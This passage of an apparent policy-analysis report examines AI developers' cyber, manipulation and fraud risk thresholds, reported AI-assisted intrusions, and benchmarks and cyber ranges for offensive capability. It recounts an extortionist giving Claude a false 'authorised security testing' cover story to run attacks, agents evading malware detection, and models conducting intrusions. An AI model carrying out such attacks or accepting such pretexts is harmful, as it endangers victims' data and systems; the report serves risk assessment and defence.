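Several thresholds apply only to hardened targets, but the Forum reports limited agreement on what counts as good security practice. One tester might build a network with every patch installed and nobody watching it, while another adds monitoring software and a team that responds to alarms. The same model could take over the first network and fail on the second, yet both testers could truthfully say they had used a hardened target. Many real victims have not hardened their systems, which is a good reason for Meta's switch to typical security.

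Most policies barely address skilled attackers, although Microsoft's Critical level covers them. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, makes a related objection to OpenAI's High level, arguing that AI might massively boost human hackers before it automates their work. The level's wording may cover this case, because automation comes after the word "including" and could be read as an example. But an assessor who looked only for automation would miss a model that let ten experts do the work of fifty.

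The same post called the Critical threshold "extremely high". Less than seventeen months after publishing the definition, OpenAI judged that Astra had reached it. A threshold that looks remote when a company writes it can be reached within a couple of product generations.

### How much uplift is "significant"?

These policies rely heavily on the word, along with "meaningful" and "material". None of the developers in the table attaches a number to it. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers must therefore use their own judgement and that the results may be hard to compare between companies.

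In the phishing experiment that Jackson and colleagues cited, AI-written messages far outperformed ordinary ones but only matched those written by human experts. Two companies could read that result with different gangs in mind and reach opposite conclusions about whether the uplift was significant, without either breaking its policy.

Some policies define their thresholds more precisely. Amazon specifies an attacker with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations, and compares the model with public research and tools. OpenAI will track a category of risk only if the harm is impossible with existing tools, and gives the tools available in 2021 as an example. Meta comes closest to a measurement with its zero-day scenario, which covers flaws that would take a team of human experts at least a month to find, on average. The model must find and exploit them at "significantly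 less cost and/or time", but Meta doesn't quantify "significantly".

A fully quantitative threshold might be that novices with the model complete at least twice as many stages of a simulated intrusion as novices with a search engine. Anyone could check that, and the company could not easily reinterpret it after seeing the result. But someone would have to explain why the figure is two rather than three, and why those stages represent real attacks. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Their thresholds are easier to check, but they depend on how well a benchmark score tracks danger.

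Before testing a model, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds", scores on automated tests that suggest the model may have reached a new capability level. A low score can help rule that level out, but a high score does not prove that the model has reached it. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, then weighs the scores with other evidence, such as probing by human experts, and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject it. The company says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out.

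OpenAI's practice matters because the outcome under a vague threshold depends heavily on who has to prove what. It puts the burden on showing that the model is below the threshold, but the threshold is no clearer to outsiders, who cannot work out beforehand what evidence would be enough.

### Manipulation, surveillance and fraud

Every developer in the table has a cyber threshold. For the other forms of misuse, coverage is patchy and has partly gone backwards.

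OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying that it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, which means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework also requires that a tracked risk have a plausible route to severe harm, that the relevant ability be measurable, that existing tools could not produce the same outcome, and that the harm be either immediate or irreparable. The last condition would probably be hard to meet for manipulation of public opinion, even if OpenAI lowered its severity threshold, because opinions tend to shift gradually and people can change their minds back.

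OpenAI addresses persuasion through rules and enforcement instead of a capability threshold. It prohibits using its products to manipulate political views, including through campaigning or lobbying, and investigates influence operations among its users. It also supports technical standards and state laws for showing where content came from, because it thinks many problems of AI persuasion need solutions across society.

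Manipulation reappeared in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, where it covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to sway the public. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and sets no tiers. The company wrote this document to satisfy regulators and did not change its own policy, so it more likely brought manipulation back because of the law than because it had changed its mind.

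OpenAI also argues that monitoring after release suits manipulation better than testing beforehand. The case of the French advertising agency gives this some support, since the agency had plenty of text but no audience, and a test of writing ability would have revealed little about it. But monitoring helps only once a campaign is running, and it does not work on open-weight models.

Google DeepMind includes harmful manipulation in its policy. It is the only one of the twelve developers in METR's comparison that both names manipulation as a risk and sets capability thresholds. NVIDIA lists persuasion and manipulation as potential risks, but METR does not count its policy among those with capability thresholds.

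No framework in METR's comparison lists surveillance as a threat, and neither of the newer documents from OpenAI and Meta adds it. The developers do not explain the omission. One likely reason is that surveillance fits badly with conditions like OpenAI's, because states watched their citizens long before AI, the harm builds up over years, and much of it happens to one person at a time. Yet AI can change the cost of surveillance, which has been one of the main limits on it. An assessor who needs a surveillance threshold will have to write one, perhaps starting from how many people one analyst can keep up-to-date files on with and without the model.

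Meta's framework covers fraud under the heading of cybersecurity. In the earlier version, Cyber 3 referred to widespread economic damage through fraud and scams, and the rewritten version keeps it. The scenario includes phishing, impersonation and "pig butchering", in which a scammer wins a victim's trust over weeks or months before taking the money.

Cyber 3 is a good threshold because of the abilities Meta chose to look for. These include moving money through chains of accounts while evading anti-laundering checks, and creating and running tens of thousands of realistic accounts with very little human help. These abilities are more likely to be bottlenecks than writing scam messages, so a test built on this scenario would measure the abilities where an improvement could do the most damage.

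### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (Senate Bill 53) requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The passages METR quotes let the developer choose those thresholds, so the Act mainly makes voluntary commitments enforceable.

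The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice helps developers comply with the AI Act. For each systemic risk a developer identifies, Measure 4.1 calls for measurable tiers based on model capabilities. At least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached.

OpenAI's legal framework fits neither of these conditions well. It identifies harmful manipulation as a systemic risk but sets no tiers for it. Its top tier for cyber offence has the same wording as the Critical level that Astra has now met, so Astra has no higher threshold to reach unless OpenAI adds a fourth tier.

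The same framework sets a floor for which risks are serious enough to count. Systemic risks include those in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, "arising from a single incident". This is much lower than the bar in OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework, which is hundreds of billions of dollars. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion would exceed the legal floor but fall far short of OpenAI's bar.

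### Does a single-incident floor leave out too much?

If a criminal network uses AI to take $2,000 from each of 600,000 people, the total loss is $1.2 billion. That passes the floor if the whole campaign counts as one incident, but if each deception is a separate incident, the largest loss is $2,000, far below the floor. If twelve unconnected gangs instead used AI to take $100 million each, the total loss would be the same, but no incident would reach the floor under either reading.

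In the FBI's 2024 data on phishing and spoofing, the average loss was about $360 per complaint. At that rate, it would take nearly 2.8 million complaints to reach the $1 billion floor. Recorded losses for the entire year came to about 7% of that amount. Victims report only some of what they lose, and these categories are a small part of all fraud, but the gap is wide enough to show that the floor is meant for events that cause far greater losses than typical phishing.

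The numerical test fits manipulation and surveillance less well, because they often cause no deaths or property loss. A campaign that changed the result of an election might not count under it. The definition in OpenAI's framework uses the word "including", so the company can count harms that the numbers miss. It does so by listing manipulation, which the numbers alone would not justify.

Developers can reasonably defend setting these thresholds high, because they can delay a release or stop a model's development. A company that did either for every harmful ability would never release anything. Models already on sale would exceed any fraud threshold low enough to cover everyday scams. OpenAI says its high bar lets it give the worst risks attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. Meta likewise leaves gradual or partly reparable harms to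 other processes. Usage policies forbid fraud and covert influence, and the criminal law punishes much of both.

The forum post on OpenAI's framework also argues that people will probably notice small-scale misuse before any large-scale misuse happens, and that a developer that controls access to its model can then withdraw it.

This works better for cyberattacks than for fraud. A company that discovers intruders in its network has good reason to call for help, while fraud victims often keep quiet. More importantly, the timing argument depends on small cases giving warning of more serious harm, but mass fraud does its harm through many small cases, and there may never be a large one to prevent. Also, nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it has been released.

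The other protections also have gaps. A company can change its usage policies at any time. Criminal law prohibits fraud but does not set out when a developer should withhold a model. It may also offer no protection against surveillance by a state, as in Mali.

Meta's framework is the best evidence that developers could do more about fraud. OpenAI based its conditions for tracking a risk partly on Meta's, and the two lists are nearly the same. Both require the harm to be severe, new, and either immediate or beyond repair. Meta still includes large-scale fraud, and counts total losses to "individuals or organizations" whether or not they came from one incident, so a developer can use these conditions without leaving fraud out. Meta has not said how much loss is "significant", and defining that would be the obvious next improvement.

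The defence therefore justifies a high threshold for halting a model, but it does not justify having no lower threshold. The Frontier Model Forum notes that several frameworks already have lower tiers that trigger precautions well before the risk becomes intolerable. A lower threshold for fraud could likewise trigger extra tests or closer monitoring. It would also need to be based on losses over a year instead of per incident.

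## Offensive cyber operations: how AI changes an attack

Most developers' thresholds for cyberattack depend on how much help a model gives, which differs between stages of an attack. An intruder usually has to find a target, get in, move through the network to something valuable, and then take data or cause damage. AI might make a stage faster, let one attacker reach more targets, or reduce the skill needed. Each of these changes affects a different number in a threat model, so an assessor needs to know which of them a reported case is evidence for.

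### The four stages

Attackers had largely automated the search for targets before chatbots existed, using programs that scan the internet for known weaknesses, so scanning alone shouldn't count as uplift. One criminal in Anthropic's September 2026 cases collected 1.8 million Android apps and used an ordinary scanning program to search them for login credentials that developers had left inside. AI adds some understanding of what a scan finds. According to Anthropic, an obscure or unusual set-up used to give its owner some protection because attackers had to work out how to exploit it, but AI now does that for them.

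At the second stage, getting in, the reported changes are in speed and skill. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, based on a conference talk by an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike. The attacker named the target and asked an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, to find a way in, without explaining how to look for one. Ninety minutes later, the agent had found and exploited a very familiar kind of weakness. The simple instructions don't prove that the attacker was a beginner, since an expert might also prefer to delegate. In another case, reported by CyberInsider, a criminal used several agents to build and launch a large credential-stealing operation in under six hours, according to Google investigators.

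Every network is different, so moving through one has usually taken experience. Anthropic found that intruders often didn't understand the systems they had entered. They gave an agent a general goal and let it examine the network, write the programs it needed and keep trying. One intruder went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A skilled team might have been quick too, so without a human comparison this figure doesn't show that AI made the attack faster. It is easier to believe that AI reduced the skill required, because these intruders would otherwise have had to learn each network themselves.

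Stolen files are worth little until somebody finds the valuable ones. This last stage of an attack used to involve a lot of reading, but AI agents can now sort hundreds of gigabytes of files. After breaking into one software provider, criminals copied login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all of the work.

Collecting a ransom may still take people. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026), a Reuters story, describes an American company that tried to pay a ransomware gang in October. The gang replied that it was "too busy currently" and asked the company to wait. This is one anecdote, told by the head of a security company, but it is what one would expect if AI had sped up every stage of an attack except the negotiation.

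There is much less evidence about destructive attacks, which several developers had in mind when they wrote their thresholds. The published cases are mainly theft, extortion and spying. Intruders at one energy company claimed they could control the current in electric-car chargers in customers' homes, which, if true, would give them a way to cause physical harm.

### From assistant to operator

Attackers first used chatbots to work more productively, much as office workers do. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that, within the previous year, attackers had begun to deploy malware that used AI to change its behaviour while running. The next edition still described productivity gains in finding targets, deceiving people and writing malware.

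By then at least one criminal had gone further. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes an extortionist who may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The extortionist gave Claude written instructions with preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing. Claude then worked inside the victims' networks, chose which data to take, and studied their finances to decide how much to demand. It also wrote the ransom notes, which demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 and threatened to publish the data. Anthropic concluded that one operator could now have the impact of a criminal team. That seems fair for the number of victims, but the demands don't show how much was paid, and a team might have collected more.

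Three months later the company disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state. MSSP Alert's *Google: Threat Groups Will Accelerate Their Use of AI in 2026* summarises the findings. The group tried to break into about 30 companies worldwide and succeeded in a few cases. AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at four to six critical decision points in each attempt.

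If that percentage measures working time, people spent a tenth to a fifth of the time they would have needed without AI. The same staff could therefore make five to ten times as many attempts, but the chance of each one succeeding would not rise by the same factor. The decisions left to people may also have been the difficult ones, in which case a group with nobody able to make them would have gained much less.

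Anthropic's September 2026 cases cover a wider range of attackers.

| Attacker | Targets and scale | Left to people |
|---|---|---|
| Group linked to Russian state espionage | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and drone makers; over 300,000 identity records from a North African agency | Directing intrusions; refining the automated phishing |
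| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Data belonging to about 200 customers of one software provider; systems holding tens of millions of airline passengers' records | Setting broad goals; pressing victims to pay |
| Chinese-speaking espionage group | About 50 organisations, in fields from education to energy, plus government agencies in several countries | Developing the system, using its results, and some work inside networks |
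| Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies in four days | Setting the scope for each target |
| Lone French-speaking activist | European parties, media and think tanks; about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, some showing political opinions | Assigning tasks to agents |

In most of these operations, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people picked the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. When a security product detected the Russian-linked group's malware, the group's agents altered and rebuilt it until the product no longer detected it. Defenders have traditionally slowed such groups down by forcing them to rebuild their tools. Anthropic thinks AI has shifted that burden back onto the defenders, "at least in theory".

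Human attention still seems to be scarce. The Chinese-speaking group's agents examined networks across the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia, but its members focused their hands-on work on victims in China. This may reflect a shortage of skilled people or just a preference for those victims.

These cases show small groups doing the work of larger ones, which is different from novices doing the work of experts. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* goes further than the cases do when it concludes that AI has removed the skill advantage of state hackers over lone criminals. One group probably worked for a state, and ShinyHunters had already carried out several large thefts. Two members of the Chinese-speaking group were undergraduates, but they were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing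 for an offensive hacking job. Anthropic's 2025 report has better evidence about novices, including people with few technical skills who developed ransomware.

Attackers may also need less money than their profiles suggest, because they can steal access to AI services. The activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen credentials for these services, and a ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's credentials for about three weeks. The owner of the credentials gets the bill, and the attack looks like the owner's activity. It could therefore be wrong for a threat model to assume that a poor attacker has only a small computing budget. Such attacks may not need the best models either, since Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable and Mythos, its most capable models.

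### What changed in autumn 2026

A national agency sees incidents from many kinds of victim, whereas company case studies describe notable attackers. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The main finding of the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) is that attackers are exploiting known weaknesses more quickly. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel".

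The attackers used software that security professionals had built to test networks with permission, together with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Compared with people working without such software, the agents search faster and more thoroughly, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run. Their activity is also conspicuous, so defenders can detect them fairly easily. The agency thinks good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. Some victims were large and well known, however. One of these programs was reportedly used in an October break-in at the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

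Most of the 16 security, technology and insurance companies Reuters surveyed reported sharp rises in breaches in October, many of 30% to 100% compared with a year earlier or the rest of 2026. Kroll recorded 72% more incidents than in October 2025, and Booz Allen Hamilton 27% more. Sygnia, the Israeli company that relayed the account of the busy gang, said attacks had tripled.

These figures can't be averaged, because some companies counted incidents and others counted calls for help. A victim turned away by one company will probably call another, so counts of calls may include the same breach several times. Counts of completed investigations can be too low, because a company at full capacity can't investigate more cases. The totals also don't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't. Sophos and Huntress saw no increase in incidents, although Sophos billed 23% more hours. Incidents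 at Rapid7 rose 41%, but the number of severe ones stayed level.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes attackers moving beyond basic prompting to systems in which several agents work autonomously. Google uses the subtitle to say that this activity "Crosses a Significant Threshold", which refers to a trend among attackers and not to the capability thresholds in developers' policies. The trend fits the NCSC's account of automation, and CrowdStrike is also tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to agents.

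### New flaws or cheaper attacks?

According to Anthropic, shortages of working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and of people skilled enough to use them have historically limited cyber operations. Researchers and officials broadly agree that AI eases both shortages, but they disagree about which matters more.

Those most worried about exploits point to zero-days, which are flaws unknown to anyone who could fix them. In a forecast to 2027, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that AI's most significant effect on cyberattacks would come from helping to find flaws and build exploits for them.

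There is evidence that AI can help attackers find and exploit unknown flaws. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026) reports that Google had, for the first time, found a criminal using a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. The Chinese-speaking group in Anthropic's cases ran agents around the clock to search for flaws, and one of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. In its own laboratory, the group confirmed several unknown flaws in a security product. The French-speaking activist used a previously undocumented flaw to take over at least four websites. *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (KBY Technologies, 2026) reports that, in a government test, two models solved a cyber range that had no planted flaw.

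Defenders' own discoveries show how many flaws there are to find. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's chief executive on suppliers fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand in a month. Discoveries can be disruptive even when the finder means well. On 21 October, European governments took websites offline after researchers used AI to find old flaws in PHP, a programming language.

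Anthropic, by contrast, accepts that AI-built exploits are a danger but sees a greater one in attackers working faster, against more targets and with fewer resources at every stage. The NCSC's November finding is the best support for that view. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) likewise attributes the vast majority of breaches to persistent, systemic failures. Even capable models tend to use simple methods. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) notes that when models from several developers reached real systems during security tests in summer 2026, most did so by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

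Cheaper attacks make more victims worth attacking, even if attackers find no new flaws and their attempts are no more likely to work. Suppose an attempt costs $2,000 in labour and works 2% of the time. Each success then costs $100,000 on average, so only victims who would yield more than that are worth attacking. If agents reduce the cost of an attempt to $20, the break-even point falls to $1,000, and a dental practice that could pay $10,000 becomes a profitable target.

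Attacks that exploit known weaknesses can only reach organisations that haven't fixed them. Suppose 10,000 organisations use a product and 1,000 of them have left a known weakness unfixed. A gang that breaks into 50 a year by hand could reach all 1,000 in a year if AI let it do twenty times as much, but no more than that. A zero-day in the product would expose all 10,000 until they installed the supplier's fix. People who expect attacks on known weaknesses to dominate are therefore assuming that many organisations will continue to leave them unfixed, as many have so far.

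The timing of the evidence also points to low-effort attacks. Suppliers were fixing flaws at record rates by September 2026, but as late as 3 November experts had not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Companies in Reuters' survey said attacks had already surged by then, so official reporting may have lagged. But the rise that the NCSC reported three weeks later involved weaknesses that defenders already knew about.

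However, the attacks that defenders notice are not a fair sample. AI agents that try everything set off alarms, while a spy with a zero-day tries to leave no trace. Even if investigators find the flaw, they may not be able to tell whether AI helped discover it. The NCSC's autumn cases involved no new flaws, which is good evidence about common attacks but weak evidence about rare, careful ones.

Counting incidents also gives more weight to common, small attacks, though one large attack could cause more loss than a whole surge of them. Hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October, as much as 600,000 intrusions would take at $10,000 each. An assessor would need to know how the hackers got in before treating that loss as evidence for either view.

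The two dangers are also linked, because a model that finds flaws could lead to more ordinary attacks even if only defenders use it. Once a supplier announces a fix, the flaw is public, and every organisation that hasn't installed the fix has a known weakness. The Record reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warned of a "patch wave", in which organisations would have to install a rush of updates across all their systems. Those that can't keep up would be easy targets for cheap agents. In its forecast to 2027, the NCSC also predicted more attacks on systems whose owners had not installed security updates.

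AI has probably contributed to the harm seen so far more by making attacks cheaper than by finding new flaws. Its ability to find new flaws deserves at least as much attention when assessing the worst harm that might come, especially to well-defended targets.

### Which capability to watch

An assessor who is mainly worried about new flaws should check whether a model can find them in widely used, well-protected software and turn them into working exploits. Useful measures are the number of flaws that experts confirm, the cost of finding each one, and how much expert help the model needed. A raw count of findings is less useful because many may be false or harmless. Whitehouse warned about AI in the hands of "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals", so a test without such people could underestimate the danger. The assessor should also compare how long a model takes to build an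 exploit after a fix is published with how long organisations take to install the fix. If the model is faster, publishing a fix can put slow organisations in more danger than before.

If cheap attacks are the main concern, the important ability is completing an ordinary intrusion from start to finish, at low cost, against a victim with typical security, even if no single step is impressive. Assessors should record how often the model succeeds, how much each success costs, how well the model recovers from mistakes, and how many attacks one person can supervise. They should include cheap and open-weight models, because those are the ones the NCSC found attackers using.

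Many published thresholds fit the first concern better because they refer to zero-days, hardened targets or catastrophic losses. A model that made routine break-ins ten times cheaper might not reach any of these thresholds.

Stealth is worth tracking under either view. Defenders can currently spot many AI-driven attacks because the agents are noisy, and the NCSC warns that this may change if future software prioritizes stealth. A stealthier model would make cheap attacks harder to stop and zero-days harder to discover, even if it found no more flaws than its predecessor.

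## Testing offensive cyber capability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023 and keeps having to build harder tests. It began with questions in a chat window, moved on to security puzzles, and now also has models attack whole simulated networks.

In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated network where testers can safely run attacks) that imitates a company network of about 20 machines. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Mythos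 Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* That version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reported that by the summer, the newer models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing the full simulation.

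What follows from such numbers depends on how closely the test resembles a real attack.

### Quizzes and puzzles

Of the tests used to measure offensive cyber capability, security quizzes least resemble an attack. They measure what a model knows, so a high score suggests that the model could supply a novice with missing facts, but not that it could break into a system. The questions and answers also tend to end up on the internet, where later models learn them. Testers now mostly use other kinds of tests. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares about fifteen cyber benchmarks, none of which is a quiz.

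The puzzles in AISI's results are capture-the-flag challenges, a format from hacking competitions. The organisers hide a piece of text, the flag, inside a vulnerable program or website, and players must break in to read it. A computer can check the answer instantly, so testers can run many attempts. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the institute sorts its challenges by the experience they normally require, from a data analyst's general technical background to ten or more years in security.

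A high score on these puzzles shows that a model has particular skills, such as exploiting a vulnerable website or working out what a program does without its source code. The puzzles test these skills one at a time, whereas real attackers have to combine dozens of such steps.

Small differences between models' scores mean little. ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026) gives AISI's expert-level results as 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. AISI had earlier given Mythos Preview 73%, so that model's own score changed by more than the gap between the two models.

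The number of attempts can matter far more. AISI reports the average success rate over several attempts. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. A model with a one-in-ten chance of solving each challenge on any attempt would score 10% by AISI's method and more than 70% by OpenAI's.

OpenAI's models scored 27% on its capture-the-flag tests in August 2025 and 76% that November. By September 2026 the company had retired these tests because they were saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to show which models were better.

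AISI has nearly reached the same point. It converts its puzzle results into a time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026 AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then rose well above the trend, but nobody can say how far above. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. These puzzles can't distinguish a model that can do 12 hours of expert work from one that can do a month's. (The hours are rough anyway, because AISI timed people on only a little over a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest.)

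### Real flaws in real software

Puzzles contain flaws planted so that somebody can find them, so testers who want to get closer to real attacks use flaws found in actual products. ExploitBench has 41 of these, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a description of each flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. It earns the full score if it can make the program run any code the model supplies, and partial credit for reaching some of the 16 stages along the way.

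Scoring with partial credit shows which stage of an attack a model fails to complete. Anthropic found that every language model it compared could trigger the flaws, but none before Claude Opus 4.6 made any progress towards a usable attack. Scoring by crashes alone would have made the older models look dangerous, and scoring only pass or fail might have hidden the first signs of progress.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a wider set of tests. OpenAI shows several results only as charts, so the scores for the first five tests in the table come from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The last two tests come from Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI and published its own account, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

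| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in V8, with partial credit | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, refreshed by OpenAI | Exploit 20 V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 | 11.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known flaws, with no partial credit | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find 183 flaws in two browser engines | 79.1% | 85.4% |
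| SRE-Bench | Work out what 262 compiled programs do, at the first attempt | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break 22 pieces of software like those in OpenAI's own systems | 4.5% | 45.5% |
| FrontierCyber | Achieve 226 attack goals on current software and devices, with no planted flaws | 15% | 38% |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out 10 long attack scenarios, average success | 27% | 59% |

The perfect score on ExploitBench is the least informative number in the table because OpenAI suspects contamination, meaning that the training data included the answers or something close to them. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead exploited a different V8 flaw that it recalled. This is a real ability, since attackers also reuse old flaws, but the task was meant to measure a different one.

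OpenAI therefore built the refreshed version from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored much lower on it, but contamination may not explain the whole drop, because OpenAI describes the refreshed results as rates of full code execution, a stricter measure than a score with partial credit. Astra's lead over Sol is better evidence than either absolute figure. During this test, Astra discovered two zero-days and used them in its attacks.

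A low score can be closer to the maximum than it looks. ExploitGym's designers told Epoch AI that only 60% to 70% of the flaws in an earlier version could lead to a full attack. If that also holds for OpenAI's version, Astra's 42.4% is about two-thirds of the highest achievable score. OpenAI also found that SEC-bench Pro's public grading program sometimes misjudged which flaw a model had found, which limited the possible score, so it had another AI agent check the results. The resulting 85.4% is therefore not directly comparable with scores from the public grader.

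Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, and most of these tests measure exploitation. In June 2026 Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it looked at how many serious flaws 21 large organisations were reporting. The count was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May, just after companies gained access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million of computing credits for the search, and older models given the same credits might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited, had already used other AI tools on it. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was a clear advance in exploitation, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its advantage in discovery was uncertain.

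FrontierCyber measures both skills on products in current use. Irregular sets a goal, such as reading protected data, without knowing in advance whether it can be reached. Astra found zero-days in a widely used database system and in mobile phones, among other products. It also successfully attacked a common browser's engine, but the test had switched off the browser's sandbox, which a real attacker would also have had to get past.

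Irregular's difficulty grades deserve some suspicion because they are predictions, and they evidently did not match how hard the challenges were for these models. Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones, and Astra solved more of the hard challenges (39%) than of the medium ones (30%). Neither model solved any of the seven "Elite" challenges, but a model that could solve a third of such challenges would still fail all seven about 6% of the time.

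### Simulated networks without defenders

Cyber ranges test whether a model can sustain an attack, which puzzles and tests involving single flaws don't. AISI concluded from Mythos Preview's results that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it was given access.

That last condition matters because AISI's ranges start after the break-in. They also have no security staff, no defensive software, and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model can try everything without having to avoid detection. Many real victims are hardly better protected, so this is a fair test for the cheap, routine attacks that Britain's cyber agency reported in autumn 2026. It is weak evidence about attacks on a bank whose security team monitors its network around the clock.

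Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Three successes are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and six with 26% to 88%. The newer Mythos Preview was probably better than the older one, but the number of completed runs alone doesn't prove it. The average number of steps completed is more informative, as long as somebody checks where the model stopped. When Mythos Preview first failed Cooling Tower, it got stuck in the office network and never reached the industrial equipment, so the failure isn't evidence about its ability to attack such equipment.

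The amount of computing power a tester allows also limits the result. AISI stops each run at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the two ranges, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It finds that each tenfold increase in the computing power used added about the same amount of progress, with no plateau.

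A full run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at list prices, which a small gang could afford. AISI put the cost for open-weight models at $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model AISI had tested, got about as far through The Last Ones as Opus 4.5, which was released less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the cost of one Opus run.

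Adding defenders to a test could change its results substantially. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports 23 contests between AI agents in which each side both attacked and defended. Defending agents fixed flaws 54.3% of the time, while attacking agents got in 28.3% of the time. The defenders' advantage disappeared under more realistic conditions. They succeeded 23.9% of the time when they also had to keep their service running, and 15.2% when they had to stop every intrusion. A test that includes defenders has to specify what they must protect and keep running, because its result depends on those requirements.

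### Experts with a live target

In expert red-teaming, specialists have a model attack a real, well-protected product in a laboratory and judge the results. These can be very strong evidence of capability, because a model that breaks into the current version through a flaw nobody knew about can't have memorised the answer. But such tests are slow and expensive, so they cover few targets, and the experts who run them can rarely publish the details while the flaws remain unfixed.

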